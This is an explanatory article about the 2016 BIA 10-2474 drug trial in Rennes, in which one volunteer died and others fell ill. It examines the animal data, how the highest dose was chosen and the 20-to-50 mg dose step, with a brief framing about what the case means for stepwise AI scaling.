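# The 2016 BIA 10-2474 drug trial in Rennes: sudden toxicity between dose steps and its lessons for stepwise AI scaling

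## What happened in the Rennes trial

BIA 10-2474 is an experimental drug that the Portuguese company Bial developed mainly to treat pain. In January 2016, six healthy volunteers in Rennes, France, took 50 mg a day during the drug's first trial in people. Five of them developed neurological symptoms after five or six doses, and one man died. Eighty-four people had already taken the drug, in single doses of up to 100 mg or daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days, and none was seriously harmed.

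The researchers raised the dose in steps and reviewed the results before each one, expecting that any trouble would appear while it was still mild. That expectation failed between one dose and the next. Plans to enlarge an AI model by a fixed factor, test it and then enlarge it again depend on the same expectation.

### The parties and the drug

In a first-in-human trial, people receive a drug that has previously been given only to animals. These trials are part of phase 1 of drug testing; phases 2 and 3 test whether the drug works in patients. Phase 1 volunteers are usually healthy, get no medical benefit and are paid. A survivor of the Rennes trial told the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin that the payment was 1,900 euros.

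Such a trial mainly tests whether people tolerate the drug. Researchers also draw blood to measure the drug's pharmacokinetics (how fast its concentration in the body rises and falls) and its pharmacodynamics (its effects on the body). They calculate exposure, or how much drug the body meets, as the area under the curve (AUC) of blood concentration against time. Two people who swallow the same dose can have different exposures.

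Bial, the sponsor, owned the drug and commissioned the trial. Biotrial, a company that had specialised in early trials for almost twenty years, recruited the volunteers and dosed them at its centre in Rennes. The French medicines agency, ANSM, authorised the trial after an ethics committee in Brest gave its opinion.

Most public knowledge of the trial comes from two documents, neither of them fully independent. After the accident, ANSM convened twelve experts, mostly pharmacologists, toxicologists and neurologists, whose findings appeared as ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016). The agency had approved the trial and paid the inquiry's expenses, but the experts were unpaid and settled their conclusions without agency staff present. Bial's own full account, *Safety, Tolerability, and Pharmacokinetics of FAAH Inhibitor BIA 10-2474* (Rocha, Santos and colleagues,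 2022), appeared six years after the trial. All eight authors had been Bial employees or had taken consulting fees from the company. The two accounts' close agreement on doses and headcounts is reassuring because they disagree about much else.

The drug targeted fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH), an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. Anandamide is a fatty signalling molecule that the body makes, and it acts on some of the same brain receptors as the active ingredient of cannabis. Blocking FAAH makes anandamide build up, and researchers hoped this would relieve pain without the side effects of drugs that act on the cannabis receptors directly. Bial told the ANSM experts that it had first aimed to treat neuropathic pain, which comes from damaged nerves. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a recent review of the drug class, adds anxiety, depression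 and metabolic disorders to the intended uses.

There was little reason to fear FAAH inhibitors as a class. Companies had worked on more than ten, and several had been tested in people without any sign of damage to the nervous system. ANSM notes that none had reached the market, in many cases because the effect on patients was disappointing.

### The doses and the calendar

The protocol, Bial's *A double-blind, randomised, placebo-controlled, combined single and multiple ascending dose study* (2015), provided for 128 healthy, non-smoking volunteers aged 18 to 55. They entered the trial in cohorts, which are groups given the same dose. Each cohort usually had eight members, with six taking the drug and two taking a placebo (an identical capsule with no drug in it). "Double-blind" means that neither the volunteers nor the staff knew who was taking which.

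In the single ascending dose part, each new cohort took one dose, higher than the last cohort's, with doses rising from 0.25 mg to 100 mg. In the 0.25 mg cohort, one person on the drug and one on placebo took their dose a day before the other six as an extra precaution. Bial had worked out the top dose from the NOAEL in rats (the "no observed adverse effect level", the highest dose at which an animal study found no harm).

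In the multiple ascending dose part, each new cohort took a higher daily dose for ten days. Bial had fixed the single doses in the protocol but left these repeated doses open, so that results from earlier volunteers could inform them. Between the two parts, twelve people took part in a food study. They took 40 mg once on an empty stomach and once after a meal, at least two weeks apart, and all of them knew they were getting the drug.

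The table shows the trial as Biotrial ran it. The last column gives the highest cumulative dose in each group, meaning the total amount of drug a person had taken.

| Part | Dose | People on the drug | Cumulative dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ascending dose | 0.25, 1.25, 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 100 mg, once | 48 | up to 100 mg |
| Food study | 40 mg, twice | 12 | 80 mg |
| Multiple ascending dose | 2.5 mg a day for 10 days | 6 | 25 mg |
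| | 5 mg a day for 10 days | 6 | 50 mg |
| | 10 mg a day for 10 days | 6 | 100 mg |
| | 20 mg a day for 10 days | 6 | 200 mg |
| | 50 mg a day, stopped after 5 or 6 days | 6 | 250 or 300 mg |
| | 100 mg a day (planned, never given) | 0 | – |

That makes 90 people on the drug and 26 on placebo.

The single ascending dose part began on 9 July 2015 and ended with the 100 mg cohort on 9 October. The first repeated-dose cohort had begun taking 2.5 mg a day on 6 October. The 20 mg repeated-dose cohort finished on 18 December, and the 50 mg cohort took its first capsules 19 days later, on 6 January 2016.

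Volunteers in the repeated-dose cohorts lived at the centre for fifteen days. Staff measured their blood pressure and pulse and took electrocardiograms, most often on the first and tenth days. They also ran laboratory tests on the fifth day and recorded any symptoms the volunteers reported. The ANSM experts were astonished that this monitoring included no interview or cognitive tests, given that the drug acted on the brain. Bial had planned to study cognition and mood in twenty men in a separate part of the trial, but that part never took place. Staff would therefore probably have learned of a slight memory lapse in the 20 mg cohort only if the volunteer noticed and mentioned it.

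### The earlier cohorts

Very little happened to the first 84 people. Rocha and colleagues tabulate every adverse event, meaning any unwelcome symptom or abnormal test result, whatever its cause. After single doses, counting the food study, 8 of the 60 people on the drug (13%) had at least one adverse event, compared with 6 of the 16 on placebo (38%). The only event listed for the 100 mg cohort is a case of moderate back pain two days after the capsule.

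In the repeated-dose cohorts, by contrast, adverse events may have become more common as the dose rose. None of the volunteers on placebo had one, compared with one of six at 2.5 mg, one of six at 5 mg, three of six at 10 mg and four of six at 20 mg. The complaints were mostly colds, stomach ache, headache, dizziness on standing up and a case of sciatica, and nearly all were mild. Rocha and colleagues judged a link to the drug unlikely, which is hard to dispute for the colds and the sciatica.

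With hindsight, the exception is the blurred vision that two volunteers had at 10 mg a day. ANSM reports that each episode lasted ten to thirty minutes, while Rocha and colleagues give only an upper limit of two and a half hours. The trial's investigator and its monitoring committee did not consider the symptom relevant, and none of the six people later given 20 mg reported it. At 50 mg, one volunteer had blurred vision and one had double vision, which neurologists treat as a distinct symptom. The 10 mg cases may have been a mild early form of the later illness, but a symptom that appears at one dose and not at twice that dose looks much more like noise, and it is hard to fault anyone for reading it that way in December 2015.

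### The illness in the 50 mg cohort

For four days the 50 mg cohort reported nothing serious. On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one of the men was admitted to Rennes University Hospital. His limbs were clumsy, he had trouble speaking, and his eyes made involuntary movements. In the trial's record of his first symptoms, the entries that Rocha and colleagues mark as his are slurred speech and "feeling drunk", both of moderate severity. Gilles Edan, who headed the hospital's neurosciences department, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the doctors first suspected a stroke and gave him aspirin, then, as he got worse, suspected an infection and added antibiotics and an antiviral drug. He fell into a coma, was brain dead three days after the symptoms began, and died nine days after admission by the newspaper's account.

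The other five volunteers on the drug took a sixth dose, the last of the trial, on the morning of 11 January, before the results of his brain scan were in. All five then went into hospital, between 11 and 13 January according to ANSM's clinical chapter, or between 13 and 15 January according to its account of the trial. One of the five had no symptoms, and a scan showed only an incidental finding. This explains why *FAAH inhibitors in the limelight, but regrettably* (Mallet, Dubray and Dualé, 2016) counts six people with serious adverse events, while later accounts count five.

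All five people who fell ill had headaches. Three had a cerebellar syndrome, a loss of coordination caused by a disturbance of the cerebellum. Three had disturbed consciousness, ranging from drowsiness to the coma of the man who died, and two had memory problems. There was one case each of double vision, tingling in the thighs and weakness down one side of the body. The ANSM experts found it remarkable that the illness was purely neurological, with no other organ apparently affected. There were no seizures and no sign of infection.

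The hospital's neurologists and radiologists published a case report that November, *Acute Neurologic Disorder from an Inhibitor of Fatty Acid Amide Hydrolase* (Kerbrat, Ferré and colleagues, 2016). Only four of the six people on the drug consented to the use of their records. Three of them developed a severe illness that began on the fifth day of dosing and progressed quickly, and the fourth was the volunteer without symptoms. The report therefore leaves out two of the five people who fell ill. They were evidently the milder cases, since ANSM describes three volunteers who got worse in hospital and two who did not.

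MRI scans showed symmetrical damage on both sides of the brain, with tiny bleeds and patches of abnormally bright tissue. It was mainly in the pons, part of the brainstem, and the hippocampi, which the brain needs to form memories. In the man who died, a second scan two days after the first showed that the damage had reached the thalamus and the cortex. Edan told Le Quotidien du Médecin that his team could not match the pattern to any known disease or to any drug reaction in the literature.

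Accounts of the survivors' recovery differ by source and date. Kerbrat and colleagues report that the two severely ill survivors improved, but that one still had memory impairment and the other a cerebellar syndrome. When the paper came out, Edan was more optimistic. He said that of three survivors his team had treated with steroids, two had recovered completely and the third still had some memory trouble but was back at work full time. The man who mentioned the 1,900 euros gave his interview from a rehabilitation centre, where he saw double, spoke with difficulty and could not stand for more than ten minutes. Edan credited the steroids, but the ANSM experts could not tell whether they had helped. The experts' view is safer, since there were only four treated patients and no untreated ones to compare them with.

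The evidence that the drug caused the illnesses is much stronger than the evidence that the treatment helped. The two volunteers on placebo had the same routine in the same building and stayed well, and the people who fell ill had closely similar symptoms and scans. ANSM said the drug was clearly responsible. In June 2016 the Paris prosecutor, François Molins, announced that the man who died had long had a hidden disorder of the blood vessels inside his skull, which might explain his death, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. If so, the disorder helps explain why he died when the others lived, but not why five people out of six fell ill in the same week. Kerbrat and colleagues said the mechanism by which the drug caused harm was unknown, and in 2022 Rocha and colleagues still considered the harm unexplained.

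### Safe at 200 mg, harmful at 250 mg

A single dose of 100 mg caused no serious harm, and neither did a total of 200 mg given over ten days. But one man was hospitalised after receiving a total of 250 mg over five days, and four more people became ill after receiving 300 mg over six days. The ANSM experts said it was "as if something gave way". They were describing a threshold below which harm is absent or unseen and above which it appears quickly.

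By 9 January, the six volunteers on the drug in the last cohort had each taken four doses, or 200 mg in total, the same total that volunteers in the 20 mg cohort had reached in ten days. The fifth dose raised their total above that of any earlier volunteer, and the first man fell ill that same day.

A clean result in a cohort of six people provides limited reassurance. If a dose seriously harms 39% of the people who take it, a cohort of six still has about a one in twenty chance of escaping serious harm. The clean results at a single dose of 100 mg and at 20 mg a day therefore did not rule out a risk that no one would have knowingly accepted. But chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference between the 20 mg and 50 mg cohorts. If both daily doses had been equally dangerous, the probability that all five illnesses among those twelve people would fall in the 50 mg cohort was 1 in 132.

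Another possibility is that earlier volunteers were injured and nobody noticed. After the accident, doctors called back the 84 people from the earlier groups to be examined and have a brain scan. According to Rocha and colleagues, they found no neurological symptoms and only one abnormality, a blood-vessel lesion in one person's cerebellum that they could not date. This is good evidence against lasting damage but weaker evidence against brief damage, because the scans came weeks or months after the last capsule. The first scan of one of the five people who fell ill at 50 mg showed only a small bright spot in the right hippocampus, which was gone two days later. A similar spot in someone from the 20 mg cohort would have disappeared before the follow-up scan.

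The 100 mg cohort rules out the simplest explanation, that 50 mg is more than a person can safely take in one day. Little else can be concluded from the doses, because several things changed together at the last step. The daily dose rose from 20 to 50 mg, the cumulative dose passed 200 mg, and the volunteers reached that total in four days instead of ten. No cohort took 50 mg a day for only three days, or 20 mg a day for three weeks, so counting the people who fell ill in each cohort cannot separate the effect of the daily dose from that of the total dose.

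## Choosing the highest dose to test

Bial planned to test daily doses of up to 100 mg, twice the dose that made five people ill. It had set the same cap on single doses before any volunteer took the drug. Bial calculated the cap from a study in rats, and by the usual rules the calculation was correct, even cautious. But 100 mg was about twenty times the dose that already blocked the drug's target almost completely, and pharmacologists have disagreed about whether the animal studies gave Bial reason to stay well below 100 mg.

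### From rats to 100 mg

Rats took BIA 10-2474 every day for three months, and toxicologists found no harm at 10 mg per kilogram of body weight. That was the NOAEL. At the same rate a 60 kg adult would swallow 600 mg a day, which would be reckless, because small animals usually clear drugs faster for their weight than large ones do. Toxicologists therefore scale doses by body surface area. Mallillin, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Body Weight*, give the formula:

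human equivalent dose = animal NOAEL × (Km of the animal ÷ Km of a human)

Km is body weight in kilograms divided by body surface area in square metres. It is about 6 for a rat and 37 for an adult human, so multiplying the rat dose by 0.16 gives the human equivalent. The result is 1.6 mg/kg, or 96 mg for a 60 kg adult. The ANSM experts also calculated 96 mg, while Bial's figure was 100 mg.

The method has a narrow empirical basis. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Estimating the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005) traces it to research on cancer drugs published in 1966 and 1970. When researchers expressed doses per square metre of body surface, the dose that killed one rodent in ten and the highest dose that other animals could tolerate both correlated with the highest dose that patients could tolerate. These findings support the method more strongly for cancer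 drugs than for a drug that acts on the brain.

Bial had NOAELs from four species. The last column of the table shows the three-month figures converted with the standard factor for each animal (0.16 for rats, 0.08 for mice, 0.54 for dogs and 0.32 for monkeys).

| Species | NOAEL over 4 weeks (mg/kg a day) | NOAEL over 3 months (mg/kg a day) | Three-month NOAEL as a daily dose for a 60 kg adult |
|---|---|---|---|
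| Rat | 30 | 10 | 96 mg |
| Mouse | 100 | 25 | 120 mg |
| Dog | 50 | 20 | 650 mg |
| Monkey | 100 | 75 | 1,440 mg |

Bial chose the lowest dose cap available from the animal studies. The FDA recommends using the species with the lowest human equivalent dose unless there is a good reason to think another species is more relevant, and the rat had the lowest. Bial also used the three-month rat study, although no volunteer would take the drug for more than ten days. The four-week rat study would have given a cap of about 290 mg. The monkey, which the ANSM experts thought was in theory the better model for a FAAH inhibitor, would have given a cap fifteen times as high as the rat's.

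For the first dose in people, the FDA advises dividing the human equivalent dose by a safety factor of at least 10. That rule would have allowed Bial to start at nearly 10 mg. Bial started at 0.25 mg, 1/400 of the 100 mg cap, and the ANSM experts called this careful.

The safety factor is there because people may be more sensitive than animals or absorb more of the drug, and because some harms are hard to see in animals (the FDA's example is a severe headache). These reasons still apply as the dose rises. Yet at 100 mg the factor had shrunk to 1, and the volunteers' only remaining protection was that people who had taken smaller doses had stayed well. The FDA wrote its method for starting doses, and its guidance "does not address dose escalation or maximum allowable doses". Bial did follow a separate rule, cited by the ANSM experts, that a first trial should not exceed the human equivalent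 of the NOAEL. But that rule allows people to receive the equivalent of a dose at which rats looked well, with no safety margin.

### The dose that blocks the enzyme

Another way to choose doses is to start from the drug's intended effect. Regulators adopted this approach after 2006, when six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells, at one five-hundredth of the monkey NOAEL. All six had a life-threatening inflammatory reaction. Mallillin and colleagues explain that the antibody's target is distributed differently on human and monkey immune cells, so the lack of harm in monkeys did not show that the dose was safe for people. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) then asked sponsors of high-risk drugs to work from the minimum anticipated biological effect level, the lowest dose likely to have any effect in a person.

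BIA 10-2474 did not count as high-risk under the European criteria, and the ANSM experts accepted that Bial was legally entitled to use the NOAEL. Some critics objected even to the first dose. The toxicologist Michael Eddleston said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *BIA 10-2474* (2016) that the starting doses of both TGN1412 and Bial's drug appeared far too high. He had a point, since 0.25 mg turned out to block more than half of the volunteers' FAAH. But nobody was hurt at 0.25 mg, and the same reasoning matters much more for the highest dose. If a drug works by blocking an enzyme, then once a dose blocks all of it, more drug cannot add to the effect, and the surplus can bind to other proteins.

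In monkeys, 0.3 mg/kg blocked FAAH as fully as 1 mg/kg did. Using the animal data, the ANSM experts confirmed a prediction that complete inhibition in people would take between 10 and 40 mg. But in the volunteers, Rocha and colleagues report more than 50% inhibition at 0.25 mg and more than 97% at 5 mg. These figures are approximate because the assay failed Bial's accuracy checks. The 50 mg dose was therefore about ten times what was needed for nearly complete inhibition, and the planned 100 mg dose was about twenty times. The ANSM experts called the choice of 100 mg "absolutely excessive".

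They also said that nobody could have foreseen this when ANSM approved the trial, and that the prediction and the result differed at least tenfold. By their own figures the gap was smaller, since the predicted 10 to 40 mg is two to eight times the observed 5 mg. They did not publish the calculation behind the prediction, and a simpler one would have come closer. Scaling the monkey dose of 0.3 mg/kg by body surface area, as Bial did with the rat NOAEL, gives about 6 mg for a 60 kg adult. That may be luck, because surface-area scaling is a rule for toxic doses, not enzyme inhibition. Still, Bial had the monkey result before the trial, and one ordinary reading of it suggested a useful dose well below 100 mg.

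Anandamide, which FAAH breaks down, followed the same pattern. By the tenth day, people on 2.5 mg a day had about nine times the blood exposure to anandamide of people on placebo. People on 20 mg a day had only 16% more than people on 2.5 mg. Rocha and colleagues put the useful dose higher, at about 10 mg a day, but 50 mg was still five times that dose.

Daily dosing made the excess larger. After a dose above 2.5 mg, FAAH appears to have stayed more than 90% blocked for at least three days, long after most of the drug had left the blood. Volunteers therefore took each new capsule while their FAAH was still almost fully blocked. In *De-risking Clinical Trials*, a commentary on Bial's paper, Cohen, van Smeden and Webb (2021) estimate that a safe repeated dose would have been 10 to 20 times lower than the one Biotrial gave, or 2.5 to 5 mg a day. They think Bial should have stopped raising the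 dose there and tested whether the drug relieved pain. If the drug had not worked, the company would probably have dropped it.

That limit would have prevented the accident whatever its cause, even if nobody knew that a threshold existed, because the 24 people who took between 2.5 and 20 mg a day came to no serious harm.

There are good reasons to test above the useful dose, but they support only a modest margin. Some patients will clear a drug slowly or take too much by mistake, and FAAH in blood cells may not be a perfect guide to FAAH in the brain. A sponsor therefore wants some idea of what happens above the intended dose before thousands of patients take the drug. It can add that margin later, once there is evidence that the drug works. Bial's stated aims for the repeated doses were to find a safe and tolerable dose, maximum FAAH inhibition or a significant rise in anandamide. Going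 by the published results, the trial had met the last two by the 10 mg dose.

Bial also had little basis for setting a limit by effect, because it had done little research on pain relief, the drug's intended use. The ANSM experts counted fewer than two pages on pain relief among the 63 pages of animal and laboratory data in the investigator's brochure, the summary that a sponsor prepares for trial doctors and regulators. In one test, technicians injected formalin, an irritant, into the paws of mice and scored how much the mice licked them. BIA 10-2474 cut the score by 29% at 0.3 mg/kg and by 41% at ten times that dose. Gabapentin, an established treatment for nerve pain, cut it by 76%, but its bar was missing from the chart in the brochure. The small increase in BIA 10-2474's effect over a tenfold dose range suggests that the lowest dose was already close to the maximum effect. The experts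 were surprised that Bial had not tested lower doses to find out which dose worked.

### What happened to the animals

The toxicology studies deliberately used very high doses. Toxicologists raise the dose until harmful effects appear, so that they know which effects to look for in people.

Dogs tolerated the drug worst. They were due to take 20, 50 or 100 mg/kg a day. Some showed signs of poor coordination, and laboratory staff had to put down two from the top group before the study ended, so the toxicologists cut the two higher doses to finish it. ANSM's list gives 50 mg/kg as the four-week NOAEL for dogs, which is hard to reconcile with these events. Elsewhere the experts say that 20 mg/kg became the NOAEL because of them. Dogs in the 13-week study also had inflamed lungs. Bial's toxicology report attributed the inflammation to powder inhaled from the capsules. Most of the experts doubted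 this because the capsule shells could withstand stomach acid, but they had no better explanation.

Staff raised the monkeys' doses gradually. In tests of how much the animals could tolerate, staff euthanized five: two at 250 mg/kg a day, two at 125 mg/kg, and one female after three doses of 60 mg/kg. Even the lowest of these doses corresponds to more than 1,100 mg a day for a 60 kg adult, over twenty times what the 50 mg cohort took. Another female died after nine days at 75 mg/kg, and the file contains no particular explanation. Other monkeys took 75 mg/kg for 13 weeks without a death, and that dose became the three-month NOAEL.

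Some monkeys that took 100 mg/kg for four weeks had axonal dystrophy in the medulla oblongata, at the base of the brain, but monkeys on 10 or 50 mg/kg did not. Axonal dystrophy is a swelling and degeneration of nerve fibres. The 100 mg/kg group also had swollen nerve cells in the wall of the gut. Bial's two pathologists described the brain damage in different terms, and the ANSM experts had difficulty identifying it exactly.

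**Rats and mice** mostly had no visible brain damage. The exceptions were two mice on 500 mg/kg and one rat on 150 mg/kg, which had scarring and inflammatory cells in the brain, especially in the hippocampus, one of the main sites of damage in the volunteers. None of the three had behaved abnormally. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* reports lower red blood cell counts and higher cholesterol in rodents at 10 mg/kg, the dose that counted as harmless in rats. These changes may still be consistent with that label, because toxicologists have to judge which changes count as adverse.

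The same review mentions poor coordination and weakness in animals at doses below the toxic ones, and axonal dystrophy in most of the species. So nervous system problems recurred, although at doses far above those planned for people.

### Whether this was a warning

The ANSM experts judged the animal studies to be of good quality and found no signal that should have ruled out giving the drug to people. They asked Bial for photographs of the damaged tissue and found nothing in them that would have been alarming at the time. They were also wary of hindsight, because most animals show some sign of toxicity at the highest doses, so an investigator who looks for a matching injury after an accident will probably find one. The experts said that the damage found in the hippocampus of three rodents was fairly common in studies of this kind, although it looks ominous now.

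This is a strong argument, and two of Bial's later critics started from a similar view. Eddleston, Cohen and Webb (2016), in *Implications of the BIA-102474-101 study*, pointed out that the drug was not considered high-risk and that monkeys had safely taken higher doses for longer. They added that this held only if the available data were complete and accurate.

Cohen and Webb then read the investigator's brochure and, with van Smeden, listed the findings from all the species in one table, sorted by peak blood concentration and coloured by severity. With an ordinary drug, Cohen and colleagues say, such a table runs from no effect through the wanted effect and tolerable side effects to serious harm and death. With BIA 10-2474 the colours alternated, because some animals had died or suffered severe nerve damage at concentrations that counted as harmless in other studies. They concluded that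 the severe effects had not followed milder ones that a doctor could have monitored, and that this was a clear reason not to raise the dose beyond the level that fully inhibits FAAH.

If they are right, the finding undermines the trial's whole plan, because raising the dose until volunteers feel slightly unwell works only if mild symptoms appear before serious harm.

However, the table is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines four species in one list. If dogs are more sensitive than monkeys, a severe finding in a dog can appear at a lower dose than a mild finding in a monkey, even if each species falls ill in orderly stages. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity differed between species, but their argument depends on abrupt harm within a species. The monkeys are better evidence of that. One died at a dose that others took for 13 weeks, and some had nerve damage at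 100 mg/kg, which ANSM lists as the four-week NOAEL. Even so, a single unexplained death could have had another cause, and the review's reports of weakness and poor coordination below the toxic doses suggest that milder signs sometimes came first.

Hindsight is a problem here too. Cohen and colleagues tried to limit its effect by working from the April 2015 brochure and the original protocol, but they knew how the trial had ended, and the sorting tool they used was published only in 2018. Readers cannot fully check the result. Bial refused to release the brochure and threatened legal action, so the printed table contains only data Bial had already made public.

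Neither the ANSM experts nor Cohen and colleagues claim that the animal results should have kept the drug out of people altogether. Cohen and colleagues call the protocol competent and professional, and expect that most clinical pharmacologists would have started the trial. They object to how high the doses went. The ANSM experts largely agree, and they too noticed that the drug had done worse in animals than earlier FAAH inhibitors, which had not required any animals to be killed early. Although the animal data were a poor reason to cancel the trial, they were a fairly good reason to stop raising the dose once FAAH was fully blocked. There was little to gain by going higher, so even an ambiguous warning should have been enough.

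### How far other FAAH inhibitors went

Bial planned to test up to 20 times the dose that fully blocked FAAH. Its best defence is that other companies had gone just as far, which made the plan unremarkable. Rocha and colleagues point to two other drugs that had been through first trials in people. Researchers had tested Janssen's JNJ-42165279 at at least 10 times the fully inhibiting dose, and Pfizer's PF-04457845 at 133 times. Neither had shown toxicity linked to FAAH inhibition, and the Pfizer results were available before the Rennes trial began.

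All these drugs block FAAH almost completely and for a long time, so if a complete block were dangerous in itself, the other trials should have revealed it. But we can learn little about a large surplus of one drug from a large surplus of another, because the effects depend on which other proteins each molecule binds, and how readily.

The two drugs differed greatly in how selectively they block FAAH. According to ANSM, Pfizer's PF-04457845 blocks half of human FAAH activity at 7.2 nanomolar, but takes more than 100 micromolar, about 14,000 times as much, to do the same to some twenty related enzymes. For BIA 10-2474 the ratio was only 50 to 100. A dose 133 times the fully inhibiting one uses about 1% of the Pfizer drug's margin before it affects those other enzymes. For BIA 10-2474, the planned 100 mg would have used 20 to 40% of the margin, and 50 mg used 10 to 20%. These percentages are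 crude, because a concentration in a test tube is not a dose in a person and repeated doses can build up. But they show why twenty times the fully inhibiting dose can be a small excess for one drug and a large one for another.

The actual margin may have been even smaller. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes, the serine hydrolases, and Bial had tested its drug on only three others. Rocha and colleagues say later work has addressed the criticisms of the drug's selectivity, but they accept that it affects some other enzymes at exposures similar to, or only slightly above, those that block FAAH. They doubt that these enzymes explain the illness.

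The drugs also differed in animals. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition* describes a third inhibitor, URB597, which monkeys took at 1,500 mg/kg a day for three weeks with no sign of toxicity. With BIA 10-2474, staff had to put down a monkey after three doses of 60 mg/kg. Doses per kilogram are only a rough comparison, since the two drugs may reach the blood in different amounts.

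Rocha and colleagues also don't say whether the 10-fold and 133-fold margins came from single or repeated doses. The difference matters because a single dose of BIA 10-2474 at 20 times the fully inhibiting level did no serious harm either, while repeated doses at half that level put people in hospital.

*Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that the FDA and the EMA, after nearly 18 months of investigation, attributed the harm to off-target effects specific to BIA 10-2474. Hundreds of people had taken other FAAH inhibitors without similar harm. Bial was right that blocking FAAH was safe, but it could not use the safety record of those other drugs to determine how much BIA 10-2474 a person could safely take.

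## Choosing the size of each dose step

Bial raised the daily dose from 20 mg to 50 mg in a single step. The ANSM experts thought this step "probably significantly contributed" to the accident, but Bial disagrees. A smaller step might have spared some of the volunteers, depending on whether the harm came from the daily dose or the cumulative dose, which nobody knows.

### Arithmetic, geometric and Fibonacci sequences

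After choosing the first and highest doses, a sponsor must choose the doses in between. In an arithmetic sequence, each dose is the previous one plus a fixed amount, as in 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 mg. The first step doubles the dose and the last raises it by 25%, so the relative increase shrinks with each step.

In a geometric sequence, each dose is the previous one multiplied by a fixed factor. Doubling from 2.5 mg gives 2.5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg. This covers a wide range with few cohorts, but the increments grow from 2.5 mg at the first step to 40 mg at the last.

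In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13), each number is the sum of the two before it. The ratio between neighbours soon settles near 1.61, so the sequence is nearly geometric. Cancer researchers often use a modified version with shrinking ratios. The second dose is twice the first, the next two increases are 67% and 50%, and every later increase is 33%. Starting from 2.5 mg, that gives 2.5, 5, 8.3, 12.5, 16.7, 22.2, 29.6, 39.5 and 52.7 mg. This schedule takes nine cohorts to pass 50 mg, compared with six if each dose is double the last.

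Researchers use the term "modified Fibonacci" loosely. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, reviewed 81 cancer trials that claimed to follow the sequence. The typical steps were close to the textbook ones or slightly smaller, but 13 trials had at least one step well above them, and Penel and Kramar advised dropping the term. *Pharmacodynamic, pharmacokinetic, and phase 1a study of bisthianostat* applies it to doses of 100, 200, 400 and 600 mg, where two of the three steps are doublings. Reviewers therefore have to look at the doses themselves to judge how cautious a trial is.

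Some sponsors set their own rules for dose increases. *A first-in-human phase I study to determine the maximum tolerated dose*, which tested the cancer drug AZD0424, allowed doubling up to 40 mg and increases of at most 50% after that. In *Phase I dose-escalation study of chiauranib*, cancer patients took 10, 20, 35, 50 or 65 mg a day. Two of the four patients on 65 mg developed severe high blood pressure, so the researchers stopped raising the dose and chose 50 mg. Small steps are meant to work this way. The last increase was only 30%, and staff could detect the harm with a blood pressure cuff.

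Bial had no binding rule to follow. The ANSM experts found neither a consensus nor clear international recommendations on how to space doses in phase 1. Under the European guideline in force, sponsors had only to increase doses with caution and take account of risks seen before the trial.

### The steps in Rennes

The table gives each step as a ratio and as the number of milligrams added to a single or daily dose.

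| Part | Step (mg) | Ratio | Added (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ascending dose | 0.25 to 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| | 1.25 to 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| | 2.5 to 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| | 5 to 10 | 2 | 5 |
| | 10 to 20 | 2 | 10 |
| | 20 to 40 | 2 | 20 |
| | 40 to 100 | 2.5 | 60 |
| Multiple ascending dose | 2.5 to 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| | 5 to 10 | 2 | 5 |
| | 10 to 20 | 2 | 10 |
| | 20 to 50 | 2.5 | 30 |
| | 50 to 100 (planned) | 2 | 50 |

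In the single ascending dose part of Bial's protocol, doses were to roughly double at each step until they exceeded 100 mg, then rise by 50% at a time. But volunteers were harmed at 50 mg a day, so the smaller steps would have started too late to protect them.

The protocol also set no ratio for the multiple ascending dose part, where Bial had left the doses open. In *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, Bird, Bailey and colleagues compared the protocol with what Biotrial did and noted that the protocol never mentions a 50 mg dose. They also complained that the official investigations had not published the written reasons for going from 20 to 50 mg.

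The only explanation they cite comes from the French press. According to a journalist, the man who died had told his partner that the team raised the planned dose for his cohort from 40 to 50 mg because it expected too little effect at 40 mg. This is hearsay, and the reason is strange, because 5 mg already blocked more than 97% of the volunteers' FAAH. If the story is true, the team had first intended to keep doubling the dose.

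Bird and colleagues blame the combined approval for leaving so much undecided. If Bial had applied for the multiple ascending dose part separately, it would have had to show regulators the single-dose results first and justify the next doses. They think regulators should never approve a protocol that leaves dose levels wholly unspecified.

A smaller dose step was feasible. The drug came in capsules of 0.25, 2.5 and 10 mg, so a volunteer could have taken 30 mg as three 10 mg capsules. The protocol also allowed intermediate doses, smaller increments and up to eight repeated-dose cohorts, but Bial planned only six. Bial could have added cohorts at 30 and 40 mg and still reached 100 mg within the eight-cohort limit.

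### The dispute over the last step

The ANSM experts objected that Bial increased the ratio between successive doses at the higher doses, where they said common sense favoured reducing it. Going from 2.5 to 5 mg carries little risk because both doses are small. Going from 20 to 50 mg, where Bial used the larger ratio, adds twelve times as much drug in a range where harm is more likely. The experts found no sign that trials of other FAAH inhibitors had used such a sequence. They recommended that sponsors avoid geometric sequences where possible, or at least reduce the ratio near the top of the dose range.

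In reply, Rocha and colleagues point to the single ascending dose part, where the step from 40 to 100 mg also multiplied the dose by 2.5 and did no harm. The volunteers who took 100 mg also had higher blood concentrations of the drug than those who later took 50 mg a day. Chaikin (2017), who is also fairly sympathetic to the sponsor, writes in *The Bial 10‐2474 Phase 1 Study* that the lower doses had given no warning and that rare accidents of this kind cannot be entirely prevented.

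Bial's example shows that a ratio of 2.5 is not dangerous in itself, but the two steps differed much more than their ratios suggest. The single-dose step raised each volunteer's dose by 60 mg. The repeated-dose step raised the planned cumulative dose over ten days by 300 mg, from 200 to 500 mg. Rocha and colleagues concede that from the fifth dose onwards, the 50 mg cohort had taken more of the drug than anyone before them.

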